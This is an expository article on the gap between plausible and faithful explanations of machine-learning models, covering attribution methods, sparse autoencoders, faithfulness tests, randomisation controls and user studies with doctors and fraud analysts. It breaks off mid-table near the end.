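# Do explanations that specialists find useful show how a model works?

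## What model explanations are and how they can be right or wrong

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output, such as a protein sequence into a predicted binding site, a chest X-ray into a diagnosis, or a loan application into a credit score. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match known examples, so developers do not write the rules that connect input to output. In a large model, nobody can follow the resulting computation by reading it. An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output. The model's mechanism is the computation that produces the output.

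Biologists, clinicians and credit analysts often judge an explanation by comparing it with what they know of their field. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives this comparison as one reason to explain models. A doctor who sees which symptoms counted towards a prediction of flu can use medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. This works only if the list of symptoms accurately describes what the model did. Is an explanation's agreement with specialist knowledge a good reason to believe that it correctly describes what the model computes?

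### Kinds of explanation

**Feature attribution** gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, an applicant's income) a score for how much it contributed to one output. Three such methods are common.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the case's features one at a time, recording how far each one moves the prediction. The size of a move can depend on which features were added earlier, so a feature's SHAP score is its average move over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this case. For example, if a credit model predicts a default risk of 10% on average and 25% for one applicant, the scores might be +12 percentage points for missed payments, +6 for a short credit history and −3 for a high income. Exact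 scores are hard to compute, and the usual approximations often treat the features as independent.

LIME, a method developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum has to match the model only near the original input, a requirement that Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity.

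*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed a form of saliency map that scores each pixel of an image by how strongly a tiny change in it would change the model's score for a class such as "dog". Software displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. This saliency map measures a slope at one point, while the other two methods use a local fit and an average over orderings, so the three can disagree about the same prediction.

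**Attention weights** come from inside the model. Many language models contain attention layers, which compute a weighted sum of the lists of numbers that represent the words of a text. A large weight can be a sign that its word mattered to the output, but later layers transform the sum and may make little use of that word's contribution.

**Labelled features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE)** also describe the model's interior. A language model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds such a list from many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by the inputs that activate it, usually using a language model to write the label. *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which would be labelled "mathematics". *InterPLM*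 (2024) applied the technique to a model of protein sequences, expanding each layer of 320 neurons into 10,420 features and matching them to biological concepts. Such labels describe when a feature is active but don't show whether it contributes to the output.

**Text written by a language model** is the easiest kind of explanation to read. A model can write reasons for its own answer, or a second model can write them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model turns an activation into English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text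 to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable partly by first training both models on summaries of ordinary text.

### Three relations

People who call an explanation good may have any of three relations in mind, and only two of them involve the explanation.

Predictive performance is how closely a model's predictions match what is true in the world. Developers measure it on cases not used in training, often with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

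An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a specialist knows or expects about the world. Sometimes the explanation can be compared with domain ground truth, meaning independently established facts such as a mapped binding site or a lesion that a radiologist has outlined.

Faithfulness, which some sources call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes the model.

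*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for biomedicine between explaining a model and explaining the data, or the world behind the data. The statement "fever and cough point to flu" is medically sound however a given model uses those symptoms, but it may be false as an explanation of that model's output.

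A specialist can check an explanation's plausibility by laying the heat map over the X-ray and looking. Faithfulness usually cannot be checked this way, because the image does not show the model's mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This argument is convincing about judging by inspection, but it does not rule out experiment. Anyone who can run the model can change an input or an internal part and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

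The two relations also necessarily diverge when a model is wrong for a bad reason, because a faithful account of that reason will look bad to a specialist. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against scoring faithfulness by comparison with answers that people have marked as correct, since a method has to be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### An invented example: the lung and the marker

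Suppose a developer trains a model to detect pneumonia from 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 from each of two hospitals. The first hospital treats sicker patients, and 800 of its images show pneumonia, compared with 100 from the second. Technicians at the first hospital also place a small metal marker in the corner of every image. The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the data but is not what the model is supposed to learn. There are real cases like this in radiology. The model learns to rely entirely on the marker, giving every image with one a pneumonia score of 0.8 and every image without one a score of 0.1.

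This model has an AUROC of about 0.85 on new images with the same mix of patients. Its AUROC within either hospital is only 0.5, because it gives every image from the same hospital the same score.

An X-ray from the first hospital shows a patient with pneumonia, who has a cloudy patch low in one lung. One explanation method produces a heat map that highlights the patch, and another produces a heat map that highlights the marker. The marker map is the faithful one, even though a radiologist finds it absurd and the lung map plausible. Erasing the marker lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, while painting over the patch leaves the score unchanged.

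The lung map could have been made without any intent to deceive. Its makers may have trained their method to imitate outlines that radiologists drew, in which case it would highlight cloudy patches whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same arrangement in text, where a generator that learns from human-written explanations produces convincing prose that is not guaranteed to be faithful to the model.

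Next, the image and both heat maps stay the same, but the model changes. The developer paints out the marker in all the training images and retrains the model, which now relies on the lung. Erasing the marker no longer changes the score, but painting over the patch lowers it. The lung map is therefore now faithful, and the marker map is unfaithful.

| | The model relies on the marker | The model relies on the lung |
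|---|---|---|
| **The heat map highlights the lung** | Plausible, unfaithful | Plausible, faithful |
| **The heat map highlights the marker** | Implausible, faithful | Implausible, unfaithful |

The radiologist sees the same picture with either model, so they approve the lung map and reject the marker map whichever model is behind it. The hospital therefore cannot tell from approval alone which model it has. Approval would be some evidence if the explanation method tended to highlight whichever of the two the model uses, but the radiologist would have to learn that from a source other than the map.

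Either mistake can cause harm. A hospital group that accepts the lung map as an explanation of the marker model may install that model at a third site, where nobody uses markers and every patient scores 0.1, with or without pneumonia. A group that accepts the marker map as an explanation of the lung model may discard a sound model. The faithful map of the marker model looks worst but does the most good, because it exposes the shortcut before anyone is harmed. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped explanations would lead to this kind of discovery. They cite a data set in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome, and note that an explanation would have made the ID number easy to spot.

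Most models are less tidy than these two. Suppose a third model starts every image at 0.1, adds 0.5 for a marker and adds 0.2 for a cloudy patch. For an image with both, a heat map that highlights only the lung correctly shows that the patch raised the score, but it omits the marker, which raised the score more. A radiologist would see nothing wrong with the map. Cases like this are a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so always loses something, which makes perfect faithfulness an unrealistic standard.

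### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers who work on language settled on these terms over a few years of argument. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user. People trust explanations that fit their expectations, so Herman worried that a field that ranks its methods by user studies may reward similarity to the users' beliefs, including mistaken ones.

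A dispute over attention weights then showed how much depended on the definition of explanation. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, argued that the weights cannot show why a model made its prediction if very different weights would have led to the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a second explanation does not make the first one false. In their view, whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausible explanations, faithful ones or both. The objection that different weights could give the same prediction applies only to claims of faithfulness.

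Jacovi and Goldberg made the terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" standard in a 2020 paper. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They credit the distinction to Herman and to Wiegreffe and Pinter. As a warning, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. This would leave the judge worse off than an explanation that looked doubtful.

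*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) goes further and argues that designers should not pursue plausibility as a goal. The person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and a system built to be convincing will also make its errors convincing. A user may still find an explanation plausible after understanding the model. The paper also argues that faithfulness alone is not enough, which is why usefulness matters too.

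### Why usefulness is a third thing

An explanation is useful if it measurably improves someone's performance at a task, such as catching a model's errors. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and would make better decisions. Yet every highlight would be a false description of what drove the output.

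The 2021 paper describes the reverse case. Some text classifiers work in two steps: a selector highlights a few words, and a predictor gives the answer after seeing only those words. By design, the highlighted words are all the information the predictor receives. But the selector could choose the answer itself and encode it in which words it highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative". A reader who studied the meaning of the highlighted words would then learn nothing about the decision. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, gives a simpler example. An explanation may correctly identify the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but be of no practical use because the change is to the person's age.

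A measured improvement is stronger evidence that an explanation helped than a user's opinion that it did. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend testing whether people do a specific task better with the explanation, rather than asking whether they find it plausible, satisfying or faithful. Even a clear improvement on such a test would not establish that the explanation is faithful, as the punctuation example shows.

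## What faithfulness to a model means and how it is tested

Testing faithfulness requires experiments, and the experiment depends on what the explanation describes. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when the input changes. It is mechanistically faithful if the internal parts it identifies have the function it claims, which researchers test by changing those parts.

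An explanation can be faithful to a model's behaviour without being faithful to its internal workings, or the other way round. Suppose two models give the same score to every chest X-ray, but one detects the hospital's marker in a single internal part and the other detects it in two parts that duplicate each other. "The score depends on the marker" is behaviourally faithful to both models, and researchers cannot distinguish the models by experimenting on the inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of explanation, calls it underspecification when many different accounts fit the same inputs and outputs. Conversely, a researcher may correctly identify a part that detects the marker and still predict the score badly, because other parts also affect the score.

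A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform at a site without markers needs a behaviourally faithful explanation. Editing the model so that it stops using the marker requires a mechanistically faithful explanation, because the engineer has to identify which parts to change.

### Tests that change the input

The simplest test of a heat map is to remove the features it ranks highest and see how the model's score, such as the probability of pneumonia, changes. To draw a deletion curve, a tester removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and plots the score after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall early. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the score should rise early. Testers summarize each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

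Other tests suit an explanation that only names some features as important. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, restate two that Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed for text in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the named features)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(all but the named features)

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the model's score stays up when the model is given only the named features. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's score drops when those features are removed.

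Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses the sizes of the scores in a feature attribution. The tester makes many random changes to the input. For each one, the attribution scores of the changed features, weighted by how much each feature changed, give a predicted drop in the model's score. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = average of [predicted drop − (s(x) − s(changed input))]²

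In the credit example above, a score of +12 percentage points for missed payments implies that the model's estimate of the applicant's risk would fall by 12 points without them. If the estimate falls by only 5 points, the squared error is 49. Lower infidelity means the explanation is more faithful to the model.

### A case where the tests disagree

These tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might have three input features, A, B and C. Its score starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 if C is present and by 0.6 if A, B or both are present. For an input with all three features, the score is 0.9.

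| Features named | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| C | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

Keeping only A preserves most of the score, but removing A changes nothing because B is still there. Keeping only C preserves just a third of the score, but removing C lowers the score by 0.3. The explanation that names A therefore scores better on sufficiency, and the one that names C scores better on comprehensiveness. The tests still disagree when explanations name two features, with A and C scoring best on sufficiency and A and B on comprehensiveness. Naming all three gives the best possible result on both tests, so testers should compare only explanations of the same length.

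The insertion and deletion curves also conflict. If an explanation ranks the features A, C, B, its insertion curve runs 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, and no other ranking makes the score rise faster. But its deletion curve runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0, and no other ranking makes the score fall more slowly.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions differently depending on how many features the tester removes at once. One attribution gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 0.3. Another, computed with SHAP starting from no features present, gives all three 0.3. When the tester removes one feature at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the SHAP attribution has 0.06. When the tester removes two at a time, the SHAP attribution still has 0.06, but the first has 0.12 because it wrongly predicts no drop when A and B are removed together.

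### How to choose between tests

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. They construct a four-feature model and three explanations of the same output, and each explanation scores best on a different test.

To find where faithfulness tests disagree, Shanklin and colleagues describe every test by three choices. The first is which comparisons to make, for example between the original input and a copy without the named features. The second is what counts as a favourable response from the model, such as a large drop in the score, a small drop, or a drop of the predicted size. The third is how to combine the results of many comparisons. For example, an average squared error penalises an attribution whose scores are all twice as large as they should be, whereas a correlation between predicted and observed drops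 does not. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form, and each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Comprehensiveness and one version of the deletion curve have the same favourable response and differ only in their comparisons.

The eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues studied all judge accuracy by comparing an explanation with the model's own scores, but their formulas define different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues therefore reject the idea that researchers make these choices differently because they have rival ideas of faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. More careful measurement wouldn't bring the results together. In the example with A, B and C, the tests disagree even though every number is exact.

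Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation that names only A could mean that the score depends on A, which is false, or that A is enough for most of the score, which is true. The explanation doesn't settle which meaning is right, but the way people use it may. The choice of test therefore has to be justified by the kind of explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. They apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse credit.

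For the pneumonia model, the choice of test can depend on where the model will be used. A hospital that plans to install it where nobody uses markers should check whether the score drops when the marker is removed from each image. A hospital that plans to crop its images to the lungs should instead check whether the score stays up when the image contains only the lungs.

This argument explains well why exact tests conflict, but it gives testers a lot of discretion. A company could try all eight and report the one on which its explanation does best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which proposes a similar framework, concedes that it cannot prevent people from setting up a task to favour the explanation they prefer. It asks them to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. If testers justify their choice by the setting, the justification is more convincing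 if they wrote it down before seeing the results.

### What removal does to the input

All these tests need a way to remove features. Most models cannot run on an image with missing pixels, so the tester has to replace them. Some image tests use random pixel values, others set the pixels to zero, and some insertion tests start from a blurred copy of the image. Tests on text often delete words and leave fragments that no one would write.

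Altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a tester paints a black square over a cloudy patch in the lung and the pneumonia score falls, the model may have relied on the patch, or the black square itself may have lowered the score. Testers can help distinguish these explanations by trying several fillings and by covering an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. Erasing the marker in the invented example carries less of this risk, because half of the training images had no marker and the altered image looks like one of them.

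Another remedy is to remove the features from the training data and retrain, so that the altered inputs resemble the data the model was trained on. But the explanation was about the original model, and retraining produces a second one that may have learned to use other cues.

### Tests that change the model's interior

To find out which internal parts of a model produce a result, researchers change the parts themselves, because changing the input cannot show this. In ablation, they switch off a part, usually by setting its activity to zero, and see what changes in the output. They can also use an interchange intervention, which replaces the part's activity with the value it has for a different input. If an SAE feature labelled "mathematics" makes a language model write about mathematics, switching it off should make the model write about mathematics less.

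Ablation gives stronger evidence than observation. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. The activations in one layer may predict whether the model will refuse even if the model makes no use of that information. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does affect refusal, but the result covers only the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the mechanism found is the model's only one for refusal, or that it will work the same way on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

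By the same standard, the label of an SAE feature is weak evidence, because it rests on a correlation. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe such evidence as causal.

An ablation claim has to specify the behaviour it is about, how the researcher measured that behaviour and on which inputs. Switching off a part that carries most of the model's information will damage nearly everything the model does, including the behaviour of interest, so the damage is little evidence of what that part does in particular.

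The result of a faithfulness test can depend on what is measured. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features that are active on only one word, which makes it clear what each feature ought to affect. They switched off such features in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the layers, this lowered the model's score for the word by a statistically significant amount. But with one family of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's candidate words 96–98% of the time. A researcher who recorded only the eventual rank might therefore report almost no effect where the score would show one. Switching off features from another family of SAEs on the same model did more lasting damage, so the result also depended on the tool used to find the features.

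Cho and colleagues attribute the recovery to redundancy. Redundant parts inside a model can hide an effect, just as B hid the effect of removing A from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A model receives a 0 or a 1, two internal parts each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off one part doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A common alternative is to keep only the parts named in the explanation and switch off the rest. In this example, "the first part produces the output" and "the second part produces the output" both pass that test. Preferring the shortest explanation cannot decide between them because the parts are identical.

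A better experiment sets the first part to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which refutes the explanation that only the second part matters. This experiment was easy to devise because the whole model was known in advance. In a large network, other pathways can also make up for a part that researchers have switched off, which some call the hydra effect. Finding experiments that separate these pathways is an unsolved problem.

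Scores based on ablation can also go wrong for reasons other than redundancy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a widely used set of quality scores for SAEs, two of which rely on switching off features. One checks whether this removes a bias from a classifier, such as a profession classifier trained on data in which all the doctors were men. The other checks whether switching off the features tied to one category harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories. When the tests switched off 500 features at a time, both scores got worse as the SAEs received more training. Taken literally, the scores would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. A sensible response is to try a test on cases with a known answer before relying on it.

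### Randomisation controls in vision

A randomisation control tests an explanation method rather than a single explanation. The researcher runs the method on a trained model and on a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the explanations look the same, they do not describe what the trained model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this control for heat maps of images. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and compared the maps before and after. The plain slope map of Simonyan and colleagues changed, as it should, and so did GradCAM, which computes slopes at a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers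 they randomized.

In a second control, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a model until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a model does no better than chance on new images. For this model, Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit.

People would find that map sensible because the digit is the obvious thing to look at. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and has no access to the model, produces strikingly similar pictures. After they randomised much of the network, two other methods still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones. Randomising the weights would also show that a lung map made by imitating radiologists' outlines does not depend on them, because the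 map would stay the same.

However, the result of a control depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided BackProp passed this version because its maps highlighted the object that mattered to each trained model and looked different for a model with random weights. When an image contains a single object, a faithful map and an edge detector may both highlight it, which makes them hard to tell apart. Guided BackProp may therefore still be useful on some tasks, despite failing the 2018 test. Passing such a test isn't enough to establish that a method is faithful, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

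### Randomisation controls in language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running many statistical tests at once. The paper looks for similar false findings in AI interpretability.

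A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a property from a model's activations. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with that of guessing. In one set of experiments, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead compares it with the accuracy of probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The p-value is the number of randomised copies whose probes are at least as accurate as the original model's, plus one, divided by 101.

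- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. None of the layers was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes for nouns, verbs and so on beat guessing, but only the middle layers of BERT also beat the randomised copies.
- **Places.** Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model called Pythia-160m. The vectors that represent the words at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation. After randomised layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly and were clearly ahead by the end of the model.

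In the last experiment, the randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. A probe can succeed on a model whose other weights are random because much of the information is already in the words and survives random processing. In the location experiment, the trained model did add something, which shows that the control can also support a finding.

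Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE. To score each label, they gave a language model the label and passages with some words marked, and asked which markings fitted the feature. They reported the results as AUROC.

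In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, but in the smallest model the randomised versions scored worse. Heap and colleagues included a control designed to fail, in which a word received a new random vector each time it appeared. The control's scores were near chance, so the scoring method can detect when there is no pattern to label.

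The randomised models may have scored so well because a random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern of activity each time, and an SAE can pick out that pattern. Features in these models tended to respond to one word or a few. In one randomised model, a feature active on "small" received a label about adjectives of size. Another was active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, and its label described people or entities with authority over something. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate labels.

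Readable features in an untrained model therefore show that readability alone is not evidence of learning, since the text and the SAE can produce it without the model being trained. The label on such a feature may even be correct about when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues note that an SAE could be faithfully describing the simple processing that a random network does. But their result doesn't show that features in trained models are meaningless, and they explicitly reject the conclusion that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. To show that a feature reflects something the model learned, a researcher has to find a difference from the randomised version, and still needs an ablation to show that the model uses the feature.

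A newer control leaves the language model intact and randomises part of the SAE. Each SAE feature has a direction, the pattern of activity it adds when the SAE rebuilds an activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed these directions at random values, kept them close to random values, or gave fixed random values to the weights that determine when each feature is active. They trained the rest of the SAE as usual.

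These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the readability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on whether researchers can use the features to make targeted changes to the model's output. The version with directions close to random still has some room to learn, since a direction can turn by up to about 37 degrees. Even so, researchers can change a model's output by pushing on a direction that the SAE hardly learned, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model itself uses that direction.

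Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth design recovered 43%.

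## What specialists look for when they judge an explanation

A doctor looking at a heat map usually has no test result to show whether it is faithful to how the model works. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) put such a result next to the map and studied how people used it. The doctors' trust in a model depended mainly on whether the map highlighted the right part of the lung.

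### An experiment with X-rays and butterflies

Han and colleagues recruited 22 doctors from two Boston hospitals and 22 computer science students. Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. They did three tasks, and in two of them a short lesson decided who counted as an expert:

- **Male and female monarch butterflies.** The students learned how to tell the sexes apart and the doctors did not, so the students were the experts.
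- **Monarch and viceroy butterflies.** Both groups learned the difference, so both were experts.
- **Chest X-rays.** The task was to distinguish pneumonia in one lobe of the lung from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Nobody received a lesson, so the doctors were the experts.

Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves, then saw a heat map for a model's prediction and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The score stood for the share of altered copies of the image on which the explanation and the model would give the same or similar outputs. Han and colleagues told participants that each image's prediction came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

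Han and colleagues did not actually use any models. They drew the heat maps themselves, over either the relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and made up scores that were very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Each task had four images, one for each combination of heat map and score. Participants answered on a five-point scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

The table shows how much that answer changed, on average, when one aspect of the explanation changed. Asterisks mark the results that Han and colleagues counted as statistically significant.

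| Change in the explanation | X-rays: doctors (experts) | X-rays: students | Butterfly sex: students (experts) | Butterfly sex: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible map instead of implausible, high score | 1.81* | 0.23 | 1.50* | −0.10 |
| Plausible map instead of implausible, low score | 1.11* | 0 | 1.05* | 0.25 |
| High score instead of low, plausible map | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| High score instead of low, implausible map | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80* |

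The experts were right to care about plausibility when the score was high, because a faithful map that shows a model relying on the wrong part of the lung is a good reason to reject the model. But a map with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so what it highlights should hardly matter. The doctors still rated a model 1.11 points higher when such a map looked plausible. Students who had learned about butterfly wings earlier in the same survey did much the same, so a little knowledge is enough to produce the effect.

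The doctors seemed to give the score some weight. When the map was plausible, a high score raised their answer by 0.82 points, though this effect narrowly missed significance after Han and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

### How far to trust the result

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and are right to do so. The evidence for this is weak, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and on the X-rays the students barely responded to anything. It is also doubtful that the laypeople were reasoning well. A high faithfulness score means that the map describes the model accurately, and someone who can't tell whether the map shows a good model or a bad one has no reason to recommend the model.

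The paper also contains an arithmetic error. Han and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by their 36 tests, which gives about 0.0014, but reported 0.0001. The asterisks marking their significant results match 0.0014. At 0.0001, the only significant result for laypeople would disappear, and so would three of the eight for experts, all of them from images with a low score. The finding about experts therefore holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the printed threshold suggests.

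The description of who was in the analysis is also doubtful. Han and colleagues write that they kept only experts who classified all four images correctly and laypeople who classified all four incorrectly. Someone who guesses gets all four wrong only one time in 16, yet the students' averages for the X-rays fit a group of 22, which is every student in the study. The actual rule was probably different. The test statistics for the doctors' two significant X-ray results are also identical to those for one of the groups in the monarch and viceroy task, although the averages differ. This may be a copying mistake.

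A more basic limitation is that participants had only just learned what the faithfulness score meant, while the doctors had known the anatomy for years. They may have distrusted an unfamiliar number without disregarding faithfulness itself. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the scores. Doctors might give more weight to a test they could watch, such as one that erases part of the image and shows how the prediction changes.

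### Related findings from 2025 and 2026

Several later studies are relevant to these results, although none repeats the experiment. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) surveyed radiologists, who defined explainability as a model's ability to focus on clinically relevant features and to give several forms of explanation. The first part of this definition describes a good model rather than a good explanation. By that standard, the faithful map of the marker model in the invented example would fail to provide explainability. Yet the senior radiologists in the survey were concerned about biased training data, which such a map can reveal.

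Other evidence suggests that laypeople also go by plausibility when they have opinions about the subject. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) analysed written comments from 698 people about explanations of algorithmic decisions. In 135 comments, people preferred or disliked an explanation because it mentioned a feature they considered critical or unnecessary. They often named income and employment when the decision was about a loan. The students in the X-ray task had no such opinions, which may be why plausibility made so little difference to them.

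Knowledge can also protect people from a misleading explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged a language model's solutions to problems and rated how well they knew each problem. People who knew the answer at once did very well when they saw a summary of the model's reasoning, and they rarely trusted the model wrongly. But the same kind of summary did more harm than any other explanation tested when people thought they might solve the problem with more time. Someone who knows the answer can check the output directly. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study could also check whether a diagnosis was right, but that didn't tell them how the model had reached it.

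Whether specialists approve of an explanation also depends on what the researcher asks them. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) compared three kinds of explanation for a diagnosis. The experts rated arguments based on feature attribution as the most plausible, but most would not use any of the three to explain a case to a colleague.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

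Two experiments recorded what the same three professional fraud analysts thought of explanations and how well they worked with them. The analysts review purchases from an online retailer. A model scores each purchase's risk of fraud, and the analysts decide most of the cases with middling scores.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first gave the analysts the transaction data, then added the model's score, and then added an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models built from decision trees. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline each one.

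In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) changed the set-up to match the analysts' real job. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in normal business, and analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The study used 500 purchases for each version of the display, compared with 200 or 300 in the earlier study. Two new versions showed worthless explanations, one made of randomly chosen features and the other of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

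Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Under their assumptions, blocking a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer $80 on average, because some customers pay another way but others leave for good. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including the risk of attracting more fraud and of penalties from card companies. The measure is the total cost of errors divided by the value of all legitimate orders, counting each $100 order as $400 to include the customer's future purchases.

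| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per case, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
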